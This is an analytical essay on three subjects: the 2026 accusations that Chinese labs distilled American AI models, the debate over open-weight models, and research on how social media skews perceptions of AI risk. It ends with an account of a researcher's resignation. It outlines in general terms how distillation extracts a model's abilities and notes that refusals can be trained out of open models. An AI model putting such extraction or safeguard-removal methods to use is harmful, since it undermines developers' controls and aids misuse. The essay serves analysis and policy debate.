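Many people online were delighted. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, quotes a Reddit user's "How the turn tables", a line from the sitcom *The Office*. He also notes that Anthropic had settled with authors for $1.5 billion over the books it used for training. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, wrote that Anthropic was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", in a post that Republic World reprinted in *Elon Musk Accuses Anthropic Of 'Stealing Training Data' Amid Distillation Attack Fears* (2026). Musk also mentioned "multi-billion-dollar settlements", which exaggerates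 the one Lichtenberg describes.

The retort is a reasonable answer to Anthropic's presenting itself as the injured party. An American judge ruled in 2025 that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, and the settlement concerned the piracy. A Chinese company could say by analogy that it paid for Claude's answers and learned from them, and that its only offence was the false accounts. But both companies could be at fault, and the retort does not help anyone decide whether the copying took place, how useful it was, or whether governments should worry about it.

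A reader of Interconnects made a more careful objection, suspecting that Anthropic was using national security to justify asking Congress for a rule it wanted anyway. Anthropic's terms forbid everyone, not only Chinese laboratories, from using Claude's output to build a competitor, and American academics used to worry about such clauses. This is LeCun's capture argument again, and it fits better than it did in November because Anthropic had now warned that open release would multiply the danger from distilled models and was asking policymakers to act.

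The White House repeated the accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports an April memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused mostly China-based groups of using proxy accounts to extract American models' capabilities. But LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that Kratsios called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

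In July he accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The next day *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted researchers who said there was no evidence for this. Some of them pointed to K3's own technical innovations. In September the three agencies repeated the accusation against Moonshot, named five other companies and called distillation the "core" of their strategy.

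China's commerce ministry replied that the charge was groundless and that distillation was a normal practice that American companies also used. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) add that the agencies published no evidence. That is a largely fair description of the public document. The agencies name models, dates and techniques, but they don't show how they know or measure how much any model improved.

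#### How much did copying help?

In February Lambert thought that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. But he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. That was a lot of material, since his own team had used about 20 billion tokens for one stage of training an open model, but he still doubted that it was crucial.

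Lambert disagrees with the agencies more directly about Kimi K3. In *How distillation is used today*, he argues that Moonshot had too little time between the releases of Fable 5 and K3 for the copying to matter. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Both could be right if Moonshot collected the data but got little out of it. Lambert knows how such training works but has no inside information about Moonshot. The agencies may have some, but they have not published it.

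Reuters reporters later reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents. Their report, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), cites an American official who says Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work disagree, and also credit engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that the practice is widespread and that Beijing encourages distillation in general, though it does not tell companies to distil American models. They cannot show how large the gap would be without distillation.

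### Neither locked nor open

To distil a stronger model, a laboratory sends it a list of questions, keeps the good answers, preferably with the reasoning, and trains its own model to predict those answers piece by piece. Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. Lambert says that larger collections run to about a million questions and help most when a model is moving into a field where it is weak.

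The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the student model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever worked. The attempts have to come from the student rather than another model, so the company training it needs computing power to generate them. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as this stage grows. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that smaller ones sometimes work better for reasons nobody fully understands. So distillation can save a company a lot of time, but the company still needs chips to reach the frontier.

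In 2024 both sides talked as though a laboratory had to either keep its model's abilities to itself or give them away. Distillation makes a third outcome possible, in which the laboratory keeps its weights and methods secret but passes on part of the model's abilities by selling answers that others can use to train their own models.

| How a rival gets the ability | What the rival ends up with | What would stop it |
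|---|---|---|
| Stealing the weights | The whole model | Securing the computers that hold them |
| Stealing the methods | The knowledge to train its own | Secrecy and vetting among staff |
| Distillation | Selected skills, after more training | Checking customers, hiding the reasoning, or selling to fewer people |
| Downloading an open-weight model | The whole model | Not releasing it |

Aschenbrenner's sealed buildings and vetted researchers would do almost nothing to stop distillation, because it doesn't require access to the building. The measures that would work affect customers. The three agencies advise companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect copying, so an honest customer who looks suspicious will get worse answers without knowing why. A company could also stop selling direct access to its model and offer only its own finished products. Lambert doubts any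 leading laboratory will do this soon, since so many other businesses build on that access.

Distillation is also a problem for defenders of openness, because if an open model learned part of what it knows from a closed one, its success does not show that open development could have got there alone. The Shanghai researchers similarly warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. How long they would have to wait is uncertain, but Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to closed models would be only a temporary setback, and would hurt small independent laboratories more than large companies with plenty of their own data.

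Laboratories can also distill open models. Even if American companies managed to shut every copier out, Chinese laboratories could still learn from one another's releases, and so could Americans. China's commerce ministry says that many American companies have already distilled Chinese models. One of Lambert's readers suggested celebrating this copying as an exchange that benefits both countries, since Anthropic's engineers can read what the Chinese laboratories publish. That view is too optimistic if the two governments are racing towards a weapon, but it describes ordinary commercial research fairly well.

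### Open models in late 2026

In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it called its most capable open-weight model of its size, and said that it had reduced the model's hacking ability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported the decision in the context of growing fear of AI-driven attacks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data before it released the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent, still above its predecessor's 33 per cent.

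A company that gives its models away accepted that some abilities are too dangerous to give away in full, which is a real concession to the critics. But the new model is still far better at hacking than the old one, and anyone who downloads it can try to train the missing knowledge back in. The developer has no control over the model after release, so removing the material beforehand is one of the few precautions it can take.

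A month later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency attributed the rise to attackers pairing automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

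The agency's account makes Murphy's warning from a year earlier look more justified than LeCun allowed, although what it describes falls far short of "destroy us". Critics of open models can fairly cite the account, but only if they quote all of it. Attackers can also reach closed models through resold access, the same sort of grey market that Anthropic says the distillers used.

#### The case for open models

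Open models give buyers a choice and push prices down. The two-year scorecard reports that Chinese open models sell at a fraction of the price of leading American ones, and Chen and Li say that nearly 200 American start-ups asked their government not to cut off their access. Global Times has an obvious interest in reporting this, but the start-ups' motive is easy to believe.

Outsiders can also study how an open model works internally, test it without asking permission, and repeat the test years later on the same weights. With a closed model, they depend on the developer for access. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report from September 2026 that Anthropic would not let Britain's AI Security Institute test its newest model before it came out.

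The argument about power matters most to LeCun. In September 2023 he urged senators to protect the free exchange of research, code and trained models, according to *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*, from NYU's Courant Institute. In the post about regulation he argued that AI will eventually hold most of human knowledge, so people everywhere need to be able to contribute to it, as they do to Wikipedia. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because downloading a model's weights does not give anyone the computing power to train the next one, which is still limited to a few companies. But people who have a copy can at least alter it and keep using it if its maker changes the terms or goes out of business.

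#### The case against

Two American senators told Meta in 2023, after the weights of its LLaMA model leaked, that nobody can recall an open model. In their letter, which appears in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* from Senator Hawley's office, they wrote that ChatGPT refused to write a message in which a swindler poses as someone's son and asks for money, while LLaMA wrote it. A company can fix such a fault in a closed model for every user at once, but if the model is open, people who prefer the faulty version will keep it even after the company publishes a better one.

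Misuse of open models is harder to detect and to stop. Anthropic found the 2025 spies because their requests passed through its computers. A developer who publishes weights has no record of users' requests and no accounts to ban, and people can remove a model's refusals with a modest amount of further training.

Supporters of open models usually reply that the models' risks should be compared with what attackers could do without them. The British agency's remark that the attacks were not new supports this argument for now. It is less reassuring about the future, given how quickly the Kimi models improved at hacking. Some abilities, such as help with biological weapons, could also do great harm even if only one user in a million misused them.

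People argue past each other partly because nobody can switch off an open model once it has been downloaded, which worries a regulator who fears misuse but reassures a foreign business that fears losing access. Chen and Li write, citing the same Financial Times report, that Washington had used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models for a time. A foreign company with its own copy of Kimi would not have had to worry about those restrictions.

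### How the 2024 forecasts held up

Two retrospectives on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jamie Harris's *How did Leopold do?* (2026) and the two-year scorecard, find that Aschenbrenner was right about the huge sums companies would spend but underestimated Chinese innovation and open models. Harris adds that he was right about the growing rivalry with China. The two retrospectives' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both authors had Claude do much of the research, and Claude's maker is a party to the quarrel over copying.

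Aschenbrenner's forecast about theft is the hardest to grade. He expected poorly guarded American laboratories to leak their key breakthroughs within 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026, and Harris judges security to be roughly as poor as Aschenbrenner described. One of Harris's readers objected that China had not mounted a state cyberattack to steal weights or secret methods, and suggested that distillation might be cheaper and easier. Another replied that the evidence might not have come out yet. That is possible, since successful spies keep quiet, but one could defend the forecast this way no matter how long no evidence appeared.

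In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, the Google employee whose use of Apple Notes Aschenbrenner had cited as evidence. Ding took secrets about AI chips and computing systems before the essays appeared, so the verdict supports that evidence but not Aschenbrenner's prediction.

In June 2026 the scorecard put the best open models three to six months behind the best closed ones. A reader replied that open models were "waaaaaay behind" and that investors clearly believed in the closed companies' advantage. The author partly conceded, calling the forecast wrong as worded but admitting that the margin was not huge. Part of the dispute is about what to measure. A six-month lag matters little to someone waiting for a cheaper office assistant, but it matters more in hacking, where a score can more than double from one version to the next. Laboratories also have stronger models that they have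 not released, so their lead over the models anyone can download is larger than a comparison of released products suggests. By December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Aschenbrenner could say that he predicted a large American lead only if the laboratories stopped leaking, and that distillation is a leak. The scorecard anticipates this objection and argues that an advantage does not last if rivals can copy it cheaply, whatever one calls the copying. It would reopen the verdict if someone showed that open models owe much of their performance to distillation and if companies then blocked distillation permanently. The American agencies have since asserted the first, but Chinese developers are still distilling.

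The scorecard also argues that the spread of AI weakens the case for an arms race, because locking up a model delays rivals by only a few months. A lead of three to six months does make Aschenbrenner's plan look unworkable, since it relied on a lead of about two years, but it also makes the close race he feared look more likely. Some of Harris's readers doubt that there is a race at all. One points out that the Chinese government has delayed imports of Nvidia chips to help its own chipmaker, which a government in a hurry to build AGI would presumably not do.

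### Who changed their mind

When people draw the same conclusion from opposite events, it is a sign that their position has become a badge of loyalty. When DeepSeek appeared to have succeeded through ingenuity, Amodei said that chip controls mattered more. When his company found that Chinese laboratories had been copying, it said that this strengthened the case for chip controls. People have also answered a campaign for safety rules, a hacking report and a complaint about copying with the same charge of "regulatory capture". China's commerce ministry called the copying accusations groundless and the practice normal in the same statement.

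None of this proves bad faith. Anthropic supports its view by arguing that copying on this scale takes advanced chips. Lambert, who has little sympathy for its campaign, also thinks that restricting chips would achieve far more than policing accounts. But a reader who hears one of these conclusions after a new event learns very little about the event.

The Trump administration's shift is harder to interpret. In October 2025 its AI adviser accused Anthropic of spreading fear, and six months later its science adviser repeated Anthropic's accusation against China, including the phrase "industrial-scale". The two positions are consistent if the aim is to beat China and leave American companies alone, so the administration may have moved closer to Anthropic without changing its views much.

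OpenAI did change its position on open models. Days after R1 appeared, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about them, and in August 2025 it released two. The American agencies now list one of the two among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI had made it free for anyone to use.

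## Who posts about AI risk, and what do readers wrongly infer from them?

A few dozen company heads, investors, well-known researchers and newsletter writers supplied most of the online arguments over spying and open models. Someone who follows such arguments on X could easily assume that these people's views are typical of AI researchers, or even of Americans. How wrong that would be depends on how few people do most of the posting and whether their opinions differ from everyone else's.

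### A few people write most of the posts

The American polling organisation Pew has measured how unevenly people tweet by asking survey respondents for their Twitter handles and counting their tweets. Pew Research Center (2019) found that the most active 10 per cent of American adults on the site wrote 80 per cent of all tweets by American adults. For a later study, *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter*, Pew tracked 917 public accounts through the summer of 2021 and found that the busiest quarter wrote 97 per cent of the tweets. The median user in that quarter posted 65 times a month, while the median for everyone else was zero.

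Most of what the busiest quarter of users posted was retweets (49 per cent) or replies (33 per cent), and only 14 per cent was original. Posting a lot does not make someone influential. The busiest users typically had 230 followers and received an average of 37 likes and one retweet a month across all their posts. The people whose warnings about AI reach millions are a far smaller group. Pew's figures leave out companies, automated accounts and everyone outside the United States, all of which take part in arguments about AI.

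Most American adults do not use X. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* reports that 21 per cent say they ever use it, compared with 84 per cent for YouTube, 37 per cent for TikTok, 26 per cent for Reddit, 8 per cent for Threads and 4 per cent for Bluesky. If posting on X was still as concentrated among a few users in 2025 as it was in 2021, about one American adult in twenty wrote nearly everything that American adults posted there, on any subject. This estimate is rough because the site has changed owner since 2021 and many of its users have left.

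#### How a tenth of the people can write two thirds of the posts

Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 hold extreme views about AI and post 20 times each, while the other 900 post once each. Those 100 people write 2,000 of the 2,900 posts, or about 69 per cent.

The numbers are invented, but a ratio of twenty to one is plausible. Pew's 2019 figures imply that the most active tenth of users wrote 36 times as many tweets per person as the rest. In the example, the extreme tenth would fill half the feed by posting only nine times as often as the others.

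However, the example assumes that the people who post constantly are the same people who hold extreme views. If heavy posters held the same mix of views as everyone else, the feed would represent the group accurately even if they wrote nearly every post. The table keeps the same 1,000 people, with 100 heavy posters and 100 people who hold the extreme view, and changes only how many people are in both groups.

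| Heavy posters who hold the extreme view | Light posters who hold it | Share of posts expressing it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 69% |
| 50 of 100 | 50 of 900 | 36% |
| 20 of 100 | 80 of 900 | 17% |
| 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 10% |

Pew's own evidence suggests that many opinions belong near the bottom of the table. In 2019 it found that frequent and rare tweeters differed only modestly in many attitudes. In 2021 it again found the two groups fairly similar, except that frequent tweeters were more often under 30. People who quote the 80 or 97 per cent figure as proof that Twitter misrepresents the public usually leave out these findings.

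Politics may be different, since the most active tenth of users in 2019 were much more likely to say they regularly tweeted about it. Birchtree's *It's just a slice* quotes the psychologist Jay Van Bavel as saying that 10 per cent of users produce roughly 97 per cent of political tweets. AI risk may be closer to politics than to most subjects, because people who think AI will kill everyone or that the whole industry is a fraud have a strong reason to post about it, while people who find AI fairly useful and a little worrying have little reason to. This is a guess, since Pew did not ask about AI in these studies.

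### Who writes about AI

The people who tweeted about AI before ChatGPT mostly worked in or around technology. For *Tweeting AI*, Manikonda and Kambhampati (2017) collected about 200,000 tweets that 33,000 users posted in February 2017 with hashtags such as #ai and #bigdata. The most common job titles in the users' profiles were manager, entrepreneur and consultant. The tweets were very cheerful, perhaps partly because hashtags like these attract people with something to sell.

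The study also compared these users with 9,851 accounts it classed as experts, and reported that the experts were more negative about AI. Its scores support this only in part. The experts used more words expressing negative emotion (scoring 0.60 against the others' 0.25), but they also used more expressing positive emotion (3.25 against 0.82). Their ratio of positive to negative was higher, at about five to one against three to one. A reader who saw only the summary would think AI experts were much gloomier than the data support.

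For a small study in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020), Krafft, Young and colleagues collected 300 tweets containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence" over three weeks in spring 2019. They found that 172 were about the technology. Of these, eight concerned existential risk, seven discrimination and six economic inequality. About a quarter concerned positive or neutral matters such as modernisation.

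Krafft and colleagues concluded that the sample showed "significant public concern" about the three issues. That is a strong conclusion to draw from at most 21 mentions. Even if the tweets were a random sample of all tweets about AI, eight in 172 would be compatible with a true share of about 2 to 9 per cent. A random sample of tweets would still not be a sample of the public, as Pew's figures show, so the researchers made the same unsupported inference that ordinary readers make.

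The same paper includes a survey of 98 AI researchers. Of these, 83 per cent agreed that oppression and discrimination were relevant issues for AI research and development, 82 per cent said so of economic inequality, and only 42 per cent of existential threats. On Twitter the three issues came up about equally often. Someone judging AI researchers by the tweets would therefore have overestimated their concern about extinction relative to the other two issues. The Twitter count predates ChatGPT, so it is mostly of historical interest now.

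#### Reddit after ChatGPT

For *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023) gathered 33,912 comments about AI from 388 subreddits, posted in the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used software to sort the comments into topics. The largest topic was whether AI could be conscious or intelligent, and the top ten also included games, prompts, the AI industry, art and jobs. Extinction was not a separate topic in the top ten, though some comments under other topics may well have mentioned it.

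A fifth of all the comments came from one board, r/singularity. Its members discuss the idea that technological progress will soon accelerate beyond human control or understanding, so they are hardly typical of Reddit users, let alone internet users. Some boards also had a small number of people who commented often. On r/aiwars, where people argue mostly about AI art, 249 people wrote 1,227 comments, or about five each. On the general board r/technology, 1,864 people wrote 2,440, or 1.3 each. Someone who read a hundred comments on each board would hear from far fewer people on r/aiwars.

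The most noticed finding was that technology communities were more "polarized" about AI than general ones. To test this, Qi and colleagues took 18,764 comments from the ten busiest boards, seven of which they counted as technology communities, and used a program to measure what share of the words fell into categories such as positive or negative emotion. The technology boards had higher shares of both positive and negative words.

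The gap in negative emotion words was tiny, at about 0.1 percentage points, or roughly one extra word in a thousand. The gap in positive emotion words was half that, and passed only the loosest of the study's three tests of statistical significance. The program detected no reliable difference in words that express conflict. More use of both positive and negative words also doesn't necessarily mean that people have split into camps, because one person can be thrilled by AI and frightened of it in the same comment.

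The comparison group is the bigger problem. The three "non-tech" boards were r/Futurology, r/wallstreetbets and r/slatestarcodex, whose members discuss, respectively, future technology, risky share trading and the essays of a blogger who often writes about AI. None of these boards resembles the general public, so the result only compares several kinds of enthusiast.

A simpler result in the same paper is better evidence of division. When the researchers had ChatGPT label each comment as positive, neutral or negative, positive comments outnumbered negative ones on r/singularity and r/OpenAI, and the reverse was true on r/technology and r/artificial. ChatGPT's labels were imperfect, scoring 0.7 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy when the researchers checked 200 comments by hand. But someone who read only one of these four technology communities could still get the wrong idea of how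 people who follow technology feel about AI.

X has changed a good deal since the early Twitter studies, and newer work covers fewer people in more depth. *AI discourse analyzed*, the study that sorted AI commentators on X into five groups, drew its 400,000 posts from only about 740 accounts, or some 540 posts per account. The study selected accounts because they discuss AI, so it cannot measure their share of the whole conversation, but 740 people posting at that rate could easily fill the feed of anyone who follows the subject.

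### Famous people and everyone else

The most influential people in AI are also unusual in what they care about. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the 100 people on Time magazine's 2023 list of the most influential figures in AI with 330 Americans recruited online to match the population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics. The list included executives, artists, political advisers and academics. Time did not choose them for posting on social media, although many of them do.

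The researchers summarized the hopes and fears from the influential figures' interviews with Time in 40 short statements. Each member of the public saw ten random pairs of statements and chose the one in each pair that they would rather have society spend money on over the next ten years. The researchers combined these choices into a single ranking.

| Rank out of 40 | Statement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ensure AI upholds human and fundamental rights |
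| 3 | Avoid letting AI operate without human oversight |
| 6 | Prevent AI from destroying humanity |
| 34 | Avoid using AI to develop novel pathogens |
| 39 | Avoid AI-driven competition between democratic and authoritarian countries |
| 40 | Avoid AI slowing down due to stringent regulations |

The high rank for preventing AI from destroying humanity is evidence that more than a few people on the internet care about extinction. The participants didn't necessarily think extinction was likely, since someone who gives it a very small chance may still want money spent on preventing it. The low rank for pathogens is a reason for caution about the method, because an engineered plague is one way AI might destroy humanity. People presumably responded to the wording without working through what each statement implied. With 330 people judging ten pairs each, every statement appeared in only about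 165 comparisons, so a difference of two or three places means little.

The public ranked the statement about avoiding competition between democracies and authoritarian countries 39th, almost last. This is striking because much of the online argument since 2024 has been about beating China, and global conflict was one of the five most common themes in the influential figures' interviews. But people could have voted against the statement either because they don't care about this competition or because they badly want America to win it, and the ranking doesn't distinguish between the two.

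Participants most often mentioned job losses when they described their hopes and fears in their own words, before reading anyone else's. Job losses were also the most common theme among the influential figures, so the two groups overlapped more than a headline about a "disconnect" would suggest. The public was mildly hopeful on balance, scoring 0.8 on a scale from -10 to +10. Among the influential figures, younger people and academics had the priorities closest to the public's, while billionaires and people over 38 were among the furthest away.

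Moreira and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. Journalists had asked the influential figures about their own work, while the public answered a questionnaire, and participants read some of those figures' views before they voted. This evidence doesn't support the suggestion in the paper's abstract that influential figures talk about regulation "seemingly to deflect attention" from making money, because magazine interviews can show what people chose to emphasise but not why.

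### What readers make of the posts

Someone reading a post has to guess how strongly its author feels and how many people feel the same way.

Brady and Crockett (2023) studied both guesses on Twitter. They asked people who had just posted how outraged they were, then asked other people who read the posts how outraged the author seemed. The readers saw more outrage than the authors reported. Readers who used social media more to learn about politics made larger errors. Brady reports that in follow-up experiments, these errors about single posts led readers to overestimate how angry the whole group was, and to see the group as more extreme and more hostile to its opponents.

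The research was about moral outrage, not AI, so applying it to AI is an inference, though it seems a reasonable one. Many people who read the Anthropic employee's 10 per cent warning in September 2026 probably imagined a man in a panic, but he may have typed it calmly, as an estimate he had held for years.

In *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, a 2024 review, Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel argue that the norms people see on social media are often more extreme than the norms offline. The abstract appears in beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users generates vast majority of toxic online content*. Knowt's *Funhouse Mirror Factory*, a reader's notes on the review, lists some of its figures, including that 3 per cent of active accounts are toxic but produce 33 per cent of all content.

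According to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *social media makes you weird* (2024), the review names two errors that follow. In pluralistic ignorance, members of a group misjudge what most of the group thinks, usually because the people who disagree keep quiet. In false polarisation, people believe two sides are further apart than they are. Suppose most members of an AI forum privately expect AGI after 2040, but the frequent posters all say 2028. Each quiet member may assume that few others share their view and stay quiet, which makes the forum look even more united. Outside readers will then think that everyone worried about AI expects AGI by 2028.

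Repetition may add to this. In experiments with 6,273 Americans, *Misinformation Distorts Perceived Social Consensus, and Interventions Help Correct It* found that seeing a false claim raised participants' sense that other people believed it by as much as it raised their own belief. Participants also overestimated how many people believed false statements, but not how many believed true ones. A false rumour about AI could therefore seem more widely believed after a week on X, even to readers who reject it. It is harder to say how far the result applies to arguments about the future, such as forecasts of extinction or a market crash, because these aren't clearly true or false yet.

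#### Two cautions from climate research

Researchers have studied perception gaps over climate change for much longer, and there the error usually runs the other way. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports that people consistently underestimate how many others worry about the climate. A majority that rarely raises a subject can mislead people, as a loud minority can. If most people are somewhat worried about AI but seldom post about it, readers of X could overestimate how many people are panicking and underestimate how many are concerned.

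The other caution is that the feed may not cause all of readers' errors about how common a view is. A 2026 study by Tiede and colleagues, described in Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*, found that people strongly underestimated common habits and strongly overestimated rarer ones. Guessing alone would produce that pattern. Someone with no idea how many people hold a view will tend to pick a number towards the middle, which is too high for a view that 5 per cent hold and too low for one that 90 per cent hold. If Americans thought that 30 per cent of AI researchers expected extinction and the real figure was 5 per cent, some of that error would probably exist even if nobody used X.

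Guessing is only part of the explanation. Tiede and colleagues also found that people who took part in climate action, discussed the climate often or followed more climate news gave higher estimates of support for climate measures in general. By analogy, someone who spends hours a day among people worried about AI would tend to think the worry is widespread, while someone who spends that time among doubters would tend to think it is uncommon.

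#### What people in AI believe about one another

In the spring of 2024, the company AE Studio surveyed about 375 alignment researchers, who try to make AI's goals match what people want, and members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* compares what respondents predicted about their own community with what its members said.

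Both groups overestimated how highly their peers valued intelligence compared with qualities such as collaboration and hard work. The alignment researchers also expected their colleagues to think that making AI more capable was incompatible with making it safe, but their colleagues generally did not. People in these groups made these mistakes even though they read the same forums and often know each other, so outsiders who know them only from viral posts would probably do worse. Outsiders might be surprised, for instance, that the alignment researchers surveyed generally did not expect AGI within five years. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, so the survey is better evidence of what kinds of mistakes people make than of how large those mistakes are.

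Moreira and colleagues came close to measuring the gap among the public. They asked their 330 participants how widely they thought others shared their hopes and fears about AI, but the paper's main text doesn't report the results.

Many researchers in the wider AI field think concerns about future risks from AI are largely due to misunderstanding AI research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked 671 people who had published at leading AI conferences how far such misunderstanding explained people's concerns. Almost 11 per cent answered "almost entirely" and another 44 per cent "to a large extent", while only about 16 per cent answered "not much" or "hardly at all".

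The survey recorded researchers' beliefs about other people's reasons but did not check them with those people. Many people surely misunderstand how AI works. But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who led the warnings after ChatGPT, understand the research as well as anyone, so misunderstanding can't explain their concern. People who don't know how a language model works may also worry because they distrust the companies that build it, and learning computer science would not change that.

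## Why do some posts about AI risk reach millions, and who promotes them?

How many people see a post about AI depends partly on who wrote it and partly on the software that orders the feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that 76 per cent of the active American X users they recruited in 2023 used the platform's default algorithmic feed. The others had switched to a chronological feed, which showed the newest posts from accounts they followed.

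*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in spring 2023 Twitter's engagement ranking used predictions of ten kinds of response, including replies, reposts and staying on a post for at least two minutes. A prediction that someone will reply does not distinguish agreement from fury. Early responses can greatly increase a post's reach, because they raise the predictions for other users, and the site then shows the post to more people, who may respond in turn.

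### What experiments on X have found

To separate the effect of Twitter's ranking algorithm from people's own choices about whom to follow, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 users in February 2023. They collected the first ten posts that the algorithm would have shown each user, plus the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the posts in a mixed order. The algorithm's picks expressed more anger than the newest posts, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average pick was angrier than about 68 per cent of the newest posts. The differences were about half as large for anxiety (0.23) and for hostility towards the other political side (0.24).

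Users didn't especially want this. They rated the algorithm's picks very slightly higher overall, but rated its political picks lower than the political posts in the chronological feed. When the researchers reordered the posts by what users said they wanted to see, hostility fell, but mainly because posts from the other side disappeared. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

Gauthier and colleagues ran a longer experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The median post in the algorithmic feed had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed. This comparison is partly circular, because posts get more likes when the algorithm shows them to more people. But the algorithmic feed also had 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 per cent more from political activists.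 If the same is true of posts about AI, people who read the algorithmic feed see more from campaigners on each side and less news reporting.

Users who switched to the algorithmic feed were also 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological one to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. Their feelings about the two parties did not change. Switching in the other direction had no detectable effect on opinions, perhaps because users kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm.

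Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, tested how hostile political posts affect people's feelings towards the other party. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that used a language model to check political posts for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy. For a week, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed for some users and added more for others. On a scale from 0 to 100, users who saw fewer hostile posts felt about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a comparison group, and users who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true effects could be close to zero. Hostile posts also made people angrier while they were reading, but this effect did not appear in a survey after the experiment.

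Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how often people liked or reposted. Hostile political posts also got no more engagement than milder ones, which doesn't fit the popular idea that outrage always gets the most engagement. But political posts did get more engagement than other posts, and about a third of the political posts in people's feeds were hostile. A ranking that favours political posts would therefore spread many hostile ones, even if it didn't favour hostility itself.

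None of these experiments tested posts about AI, and X may have changed its software in the several years since. It is reasonable to guess that a post about AI reaches more people if it frightens them or makes them angry at a company than if it is calm. But this can't explain why one frightening post reaches far more people than a nearly identical one.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were racing to build superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private. He was optimistic that American laboratories could agree to slow down, but thought preventing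 a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as writing "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

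The story reached television within a day. Zeteo, a news site, reports that Coxon explained his fears to Anderson Cooper on CNN on Wednesday night. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action.

Details changed as people repeated them. Coxon had written that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by 2030. Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits* turned this into Coxon's own claim about the product. Coxon is plainly frightened, but he had been reporting what his colleagues thought. Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036, but the summary of paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) shortens it to "this decade", which ends several years earlier. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had failed to say what anyone should do. That may be fair about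 ordinary readers, but Coxon had suggested agreements between laboratories and possibly a ban.

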